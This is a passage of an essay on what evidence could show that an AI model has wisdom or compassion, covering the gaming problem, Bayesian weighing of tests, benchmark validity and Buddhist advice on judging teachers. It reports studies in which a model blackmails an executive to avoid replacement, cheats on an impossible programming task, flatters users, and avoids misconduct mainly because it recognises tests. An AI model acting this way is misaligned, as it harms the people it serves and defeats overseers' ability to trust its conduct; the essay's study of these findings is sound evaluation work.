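An essay in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle questions whether people can make compassion artificially, and the bodhisattva vow gives a reason to doubt it. People take the vow because suffering, their own and others', has come to matter to them, and its words express that concern. A developer who puts those words into a prompt, or rewards a model for acting on them, reverses this order by starting with the words. Laukkonen and colleagues answer that a functional equivalent of compassion might still make AI safer, even if the machine experiences nothing. They may be right, but they would then have built at most a compassionate disposition.

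Graves and Compson cite a different objection from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that people become caring partly by looking after others, so machines that take over this work also take away the practice. Crockett similarly complains that people treat compassion as a chore. Graves and Compson want AI to assist human carers rather than replace them, though a hospital that is short of nurses will be tempted to use it as a replacement.

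*Tentatively against making AIs wise*, the forum post that compares wisdom to AlphaGo's sense of a promising move, questions whether we should try to make AIs wise. If wisdom is the ability to reach good views by intuition, a wise AI could be right without being able to show anyone why, and people would have to either trust it or ignore it. If an AI set out its evidence and reasoning instead, people could check them and dispute any mistakes.

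The objection depends heavily on that definition. Many philosophers' and psychologists' accounts of wisdom include knowing the limits of one's knowledge and giving good advice, and an adviser who can't explain herself is usually a worse adviser. Explanations aren't a perfect safeguard, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. But the post is right about the danger of deference. If a model with a reputation for wisdom advised the woman not to send the letter, she might obey without considering that its only information about her brother came from her.

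## What would count as evidence of wisdom or compassion in a machine?

A model's behavior is evidence of wisdom only if an unwise model probably would not have behaved the same way. Wise-sounding advice doesn't meet this test, because a system trained on human writing will produce the signs of wisdom and compassion whether or not it has either.

### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch have used research on animals to describe this difficulty for sentience, the capacity to feel. No single test shows that an animal feels pain, so scientists look for several markers. The animal may nurse a wound until it heals. It may give up something it values to escape a harmful stimulus, but only when the stimulus is severe enough. It may also avoid a place where something hurt it and prefer one where it felt the effects of a painkiller. Each marker raises the probability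 of pain, and such evidence has changed many people's minds about octopuses and crabs.

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations with LaMDA, a language model whose replies included a claim to have a deep fear of being turned off. Those words would be good evidence of fear if a person said them, but LaMDA was trained on a great deal of text in which people describe their fears convincingly. Andrews and Birch call this the gaming problem. A system games a marker when it draws on human data to copy behaviour that people find convincing, and it can do this without intending to deceive anyone. The copied behaviour can also be physical. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when trainee doctors press on it. These faces are not evidence of pain, because the robot is built to convert pressure into expressions.

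In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch said that a scientist who sees a mouse behave as if it were in pain doesn't have to wonder whether the mouse knows what humans find persuasive. But a language model's training data, he said, may well contain everything it needs to be persuasive.

Gaming is hardly a problem for the claim that a model's output is wise or compassionate. Judges may overrate length and polish, but a good letter is still good if the model learned to write it from other people's letters.

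The problem applies only partly to dispositions. A swindler who is kind for a week does not have a kind disposition, because he will stop when it suits him. But a model that imitated a wise adviser in every situation, even when its training pushed it the other way, would have the stable tendency that the claim describes. A system can fake a disposition only in some situations, so testers have to find situations where the fake would fail.

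Claims that a machine has wisdom or compassion in the full sense are the hardest to support with evidence. If compassion requires feeling, and an unfeeling system could behave exactly like a feeling one, then good behaviour cannot show that a system has compassion.

Andrews and Birch want markers of sentience that a system can't game, such as the kinds of computation that go on inside it. They think current theories of consciousness can't yet supply these, because the theories rest on evidence from humans, and a single case can't show which features are essential. They propose studying animals in which sentience probably evolved separately. If octopuses, bees and people share some feature of processing, that feature would be a better candidate for something sentience needs. This approach would be harder to apply to wisdom, because nobody knows of a second species with practical wisdom, whereas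 chimpanzees and elephants comfort one another and so may have something like compassion.

*On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to a later work by Birch, is more optimistic about behavioural evidence. It accepts that gaming threatens the value of this evidence but suggests that the problem might be solved in a way that preserves that value. One might, for instance, train a model on text that never mentions feelings and see whether it brings them up anyway. Filtering the text this way would be difficult for sentience and nearly impossible for wisdom, since almost every novel, court judgment and family letter is partly about what somebody ought to do.

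### How much a finding is worth

Bayes' rule describes how far a finding should change the probability of a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis *H* is that a model has a wise disposition, and *E* is the finding:

*P*(*H* given *E*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* given *H*) ÷ [ *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* given *H*) + *P*(not *H*) × *P*(*E* given not *H*) ]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 models have a wise disposition, and that judges give high ratings to the written advice of 95 per cent of the wise models and 90 per cent of the others. Then 95 wise models and 810 others receive high ratings. A high rating therefore raises the probability that a model is wise from 10 per cent to only about 10.5 per cent (95 ÷ 905), which makes it very weak evidence of wisdom.

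Suppose instead that testers put the models in unfamiliar situations where good conduct requires giving something up, and that 80 per cent of the wise models and 10 per cent of the others behave well. Then 80 wise models and 90 others pass the test, and the probability that a model that passes is wise rises from 10 per cent to 80 ÷ 170, or about 47 per cent.

| Finding | Expected with the disposition | Expected without it | Probability afterwards |
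|---|---|---|---|
| High rating for written advice | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| Low rating for written advice | 5% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Good conduct in unfamiliar, costly cases | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Bad conduct in those cases | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |

A low rating changes the probability much more than a high one, because bad advice is rare in both groups but twice as common among the models without the disposition.

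Collecting more ratings wouldn't help much. Ten high ratings would raise the probability to about 16 per cent if they were independent, but they aren't, because the same training on the same kind of text accounts for all ten. The better test can also lose its value. If developers trained their models on its cases until 70 per cent of those without the disposition passed, passing would raise the probability only to about 11 per cent.

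The starting probability also matters. Someone who began at 1 per cent would reach only 7.5 per cent after seeing good conduct in the cases where it brought a disadvantage, and someone who began at 50 per cent would reach 89 per cent. They would still disagree, but both should regard the conduct as much better evidence than the rating. The same conduct might not change either person's estimate of whether the model has feelings, because models with and without feelings may be equally likely to behave well.

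### Whether a test measures what its name says

Nobody knows the true percentages for any real test of wisdom, and a test's name doesn't reveal them. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how accurately a measurement reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. A model may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may contain mistakes, and companies may publish only their better results. Just changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a score. People want to know whether the system can do mathematics well enough to file their taxes, and the score is useful only as a guide to that.

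Researchers can estimate models' abilities by combining scores from many benchmarks, but Kearns finds problems with both of the usual methods. The method social scientists use for human abilities tends to measure model size instead, because bigger models do better at almost everything. The computer scientists' method doesn't account for measurement error. Kearns's own method assumes that size influences abilities and that abilities influence scores, with some error. In a large collection of published results, it predicted scores on new benchmarks better than the computer scientists' method did.

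Suppose a researcher gave hundreds of models the Berlin dilemmas, some letters to advice columns and a test of emotional intelligence, and found that the scores were correlated. The common factor could be wisdom, but it could just as well be model size or fluency. Averaging many tests removes only errors that are independent of one another, so it wouldn't remove the gaming problem, which affects every test that consists of writing something sensible.

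A researcher who calls a test score a measure of wisdom would have to show that it predicts behavior outside the test, such as whether a model stops to ask before it deletes someone's files. The score also shouldn't depend on things that aren't wisdom. If padding an answer with cautious phrases raises its score, the test is partly measuring cautious wording.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it. Performance can be a misleading sign of competence, since a tired woman may garble a sentence in her own language and a tourist may recite a memorised one perfectly. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the distinction to test whether models reliably apply a very simple rule. A model reads statements in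 scrambled order, such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is in front of Carl", and must say whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. Each problem has a second version that rewords some statements without changing their meaning, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy".

They sort the pairs of answers into those where both are right (*R*), both are wrong (*D*) or only one is right (*U*):

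*R* + *D* + *U* = 1

average accuracy = *R* + *U* ÷ 2

With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1 per cent accuracy but answered both versions correctly in only 56.8 per cent of pairs. In almost a third of pairs, it got one version right and the other wrong. When the researchers replaced "in front of" and "behind" with words for left and right, its average accuracy on the original versions across all lengths fell from 93.1 to 70.9 per cent.

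A newer model, GPT-5.4, was almost perfect on lines of up to 1,024 people when it reasoned at length before answering. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it got 94 per cent of the original versions right and 65 per cent of the rewritten ones. (That test also changed how the problems were presented, so length may not be the only reason.)

A researcher could test advice in the same way, by describing the same quarrel to a model twice and changing only something that shouldn't matter, such as the siblings' names or the order in which the woman mentions the money and the shouting. If the advice were acceptable 90 per cent of the time in each telling, it might be acceptable in both tellings for only 80 per cent of quarrels. These differences are hard to choose. Rewording "in front of" as "behind" cannot change who is where, but rewording "he shouted" as "he raised his voice" may change what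 happened.

Researchers can also vary the incentives. In one version of the story, the woman might say she will cancel her subscription if the model lectures her. A developer could also retrain copies of the model with small rewards for flattery, to see how much reward it takes to change the advice. If the slightest reward made the disposition disappear, it would not be very stable.

Jiang and Zhai note that failures can show that a model does not meet their standard, but success is evidence only about the cases they tested. Their standard requires correct answers every time, which suits a rule about who is in front of whom. That requirement would be too strict for wisdom, since even wise people have lapses. But a model that regularly sided with whichever sibling was telling the story would fail any reasonable standard.

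### Unobserved, or unwelcome

Good conduct is better evidence when the system has no reason to think anyone is checking, but such situations are becoming hard to arrange. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, used a test in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails. The assistant learns that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, so it has a chance to blackmail him. The researchers had to use an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version was too aware of being tested ever to commit blackmail in this scenario.

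The finished version's perfect record is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the situation was real. Testers can write more convincing scenarios, but they may not be able to keep up as models get better at spotting tests. Records of ordinary use are more natural, but they raise privacy concerns and seldom include situations where an assistant could save itself by using an executive's secret.

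Willingness to disappoint a user is easier to observe. Sofroniew and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who said they had stopped talking to most people because only the model understood them, and who hoped it wouldn't tell them to spend less time with it. Before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model's reply was concerned but flattered, and mentioned maintaining their "special connection". After that training, the reply first acknowledged that the user might not want to hear it, then called the isolation a warning sign.

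The second reply gives up some of the user's approval, which is the right kind of evidence for a caring disposition. But it is only one reply to a fairly obvious invitation to flatter, and developers work specifically on such cases. A good test would also include users who are right.

It is also unclear what "costly" means for a model. A friend who tells the woman an unwelcome truth may lose her friendship, while a model that does so goes against a habit that training rewarded. That makes the act "costly" in the sense that matters for a stable disposition, but leaves open whether the model minds.

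### What becomes of the people it advises

An adviser's long-term effects are harder to fake than its words. A researcher might randomly assign families in conflict to a model, a human counsellor or a structured diary. Two years later, the researcher would ask every family member how things had gone, and give the answers of relatives who never used the model the same weight as the answers of those who did.

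Such a study would be slow, and the developer would probably have replaced the model before the results came in. The researchers would also have to decide what counts as a good result, since a family that has stopped speaking may be better off than one that still eats together. Outcomes also depend on luck, so it would take many cases to show that a wise adviser does better. A good result would be evidence about a disposition at most, since simple chatbots that select stored replies have also relieved some people's depression.

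### Looking inside the model

The evidence so far comes from what a model does. Interpretability researchers instead study the numerical activity inside it and try to find out what produces its behaviour. This might partly avoid the gaming problem, because developers don't normally train a model's internal activity to impress anyone.

Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, including "compassionate", "loving" and "desperate". They recorded the model's activity on the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a pattern, or "emotion vector", for each emotion. These patterns respond to meaning as well as to particular words. For instance, when someone mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed the patterns' activity.

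The researchers then strengthened or weakened the patterns to see whether they affected behaviour. In one version of the blackmail test, the model normally committed blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Strengthening "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and strengthening "calm" lowered it to zero. In a programming task that could not be done honestly, strengthening "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from 30 to 100 per cent. The model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, which is a reason not to rely on calm or caring prose to judge what produced it.

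The results for "loving" are the most relevant to compassion. Strengthening it made the model more sycophantic, and weakening it made the model harsher. In one test message, a person believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was now scared to paint. The ordinary model politely disagreed and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. When "loving" was strengthened, the model called the paintings a gift and asked what the painter would love to paint next. So a pattern that researchers have good reason to call "loving" can produce behavior that resembles compassion but is closer to flattery, and finding such a pattern isn't enough to show that a model has compassion.

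As Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge, none of this shows that the model feels anything. The patterns influence what the model writes, but they would do so whether or not it felt anything. They also aren't specific to Claude, since the same patterns respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story, much as a novelist uses one understanding of jealousy for everyone in a book. They mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state in the model's activity and did not find a convincing one. They note that a model may not need one, because it can refer to the earlier conversation each time it produces a word.

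In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that the patterns amount to emotions, even in the functional sense the Anthropic researchers intend. They think emotions have two functions, interpreting a situation in light of one's concerns and reorganising how the mind works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last until the danger passes. They accept that Claude does something like the interpreting, but they see no reorganisation, because the model runs through the same fixed structure of calculations whatever the pattern is, and the pattern affects the output just as any other feature of the conversation does.

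Their other objection is weaker. Brain scans of people having the same emotion vary widely, so Goldenberg and Gross suspect that a consistent pattern for fear is only a learned concept of fear. But the Anthropic method averages over hundreds of stories, which would tend to produce a consistent pattern even if the individual cases varied just as much. Their main objection also has a partial answer. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model's reasoning on the programming task became agitated and full of interruptions, which looks like a change in how it worked. Still, the researchers imposed that change from outside, and it falls well short of showing that a model's own "fear" narrows its attention for the rest of a conversation.

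Goldenberg and Gross would accept such a finding as evidence of emotion in a machine. They do not require a body or conscious feeling, and they compare a machine with a crowd, which can react to a threat as a whole without a single brain. So even if a model met Goldenberg and Gross's conditions, someone who thinks compassion has to be felt would still need evidence of feeling.

Interpretability may do more to identify motives. Suppose researchers found one pattern in the model that represents the brother's likely distress and another that represents his sister's approval. They could suppress each in turn and check how the letter changed. If the kind wording disappeared only when they suppressed the approval pattern, the kindness was probably flattery. If the wording depended on the distress pattern and remained even when the sister was annoyed, that would be real evidence of something like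 a compassionate motive. Developers would have to keep these measurements out of training, though. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that penalising a model for showing negative emotions might teach it to hide them, and that it might then hide other things too.

### How to examine a teacher

An ancient Pali discourse describes a version of the gaming problem. King Pasenadi points out some passing ascetics to the Buddha as holy men. The Buddha replies that this is hard for a layman to judge, and the king admits that the men are his spies, who will soon wash off the dust and return to their pleasures.

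The Buddha's advice on that occasion also appears, with explanations, in the *Aṅguttara Nikāya* (AN 4.192). One learns about people's virtue by living with them, their honesty by dealing with them, their strength by seeing them in misfortune and their wisdom by discussing things with them. Each takes a long time and an attentive observer who also has some wisdom. Someone who deals with a person one way in private and another way in company isn't honest. Judging wisdom in a discussion is like standing on the shore of a lake and telling the size of a fish from the ripples it makes as it rises.

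Discussion is the least useful of these for judging a language model. The discourse's signs of wisdom include saying something profound and explaining it briefly or at length, which models can do because they learned from people who could. The rule about honesty applies much better to models, since researchers can compare what a model tells the sister with what it tells the brother.

Nobody lives with a model the way they live with a person, but millions of people consult the same one, and their conversations together amount to a long acquaintance. However, time reveals people's character partly because pretending is tiring. A spy who has to pose as a holy man for a year will probably relax at some point. A model doesn't tire, so ten thousand similar conversations may reveal little more than a hundred, and testers have to vary the conversations rather than just add more.

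In the *Majjhima Nikāya* (MN 47), the Buddha explains how students who can't read minds should examine a teacher. They should watch and listen for conduct that is bad or a mix of good and bad. They should find out whether the teacher's good conduct is long established or recent, and whether faults have appeared since he became famous. They should also ask whether he restrains himself out of fear or because he no longer craves what he avoids.

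A model that behaves well only under monitoring is like the teacher who is restrained by fear. While the monitoring continues, it looks the same as a model that would behave well without it. Wide release is the counterpart of fame, because a model that did well with a few hundred testers may do worse with millions of users, some of whom are trying to corrupt it.

The student then puts the teaching into practice, and his confidence in the teacher comes to depend on what he has found to be true. This is like judging an adviser by how the people he advises fare, and it has a similar limit, since a good teaching can come from someone who doesn't live by it. The Buddha's students also never had to ask whether their teacher had a mind, and the two discourses don't help answer that question.

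### Evidence for and against each claim

The table separates wisdom from compassion in the full sense, because different things would support them.

| Claim | What would support it | What would not be enough | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is wise or compassionate | Competent judges who don't know the author rate many replies highly, with human replies for comparison | One impressive reply, or ratings that rise with length and polish | Experts find the advice harmful, or the good ratings disappear on unfamiliar problems |
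| The model has a wise or compassionate disposition | Good conduct in new cases that survives rewording, changed incentives, a displeased user and the apparent absence of observers; good long-term results for everyone affected | High ratings, the model's descriptions of itself, or good conduct that depends on a special prompt | Regularly giving way to pressure, favouring whoever tells the story, or behaving well only in recognisable tests |
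| The model has wisdom in the full sense | The disposition, and evidence of whatever else the chosen account requires, such as revising its own goals for good reasons and then acting on them | The disposition alone, unless the account requires nothing more | No stable disposition, or internal evidence that the good advice serves some other goal, such as approval |
| The model has compassion in the full sense | The disposition, and internal evidence that others' suffering is what moves the model to help; if the account requires feeling, also a reliable way to detect feeling in machines, which nobody has yet | Statements that it cares, or internal emotion concepts that affect its behaviour | No stable disposition, or evidence that its kindness depends on approval; if the account requires feeling, good evidence that the model feels nothing |
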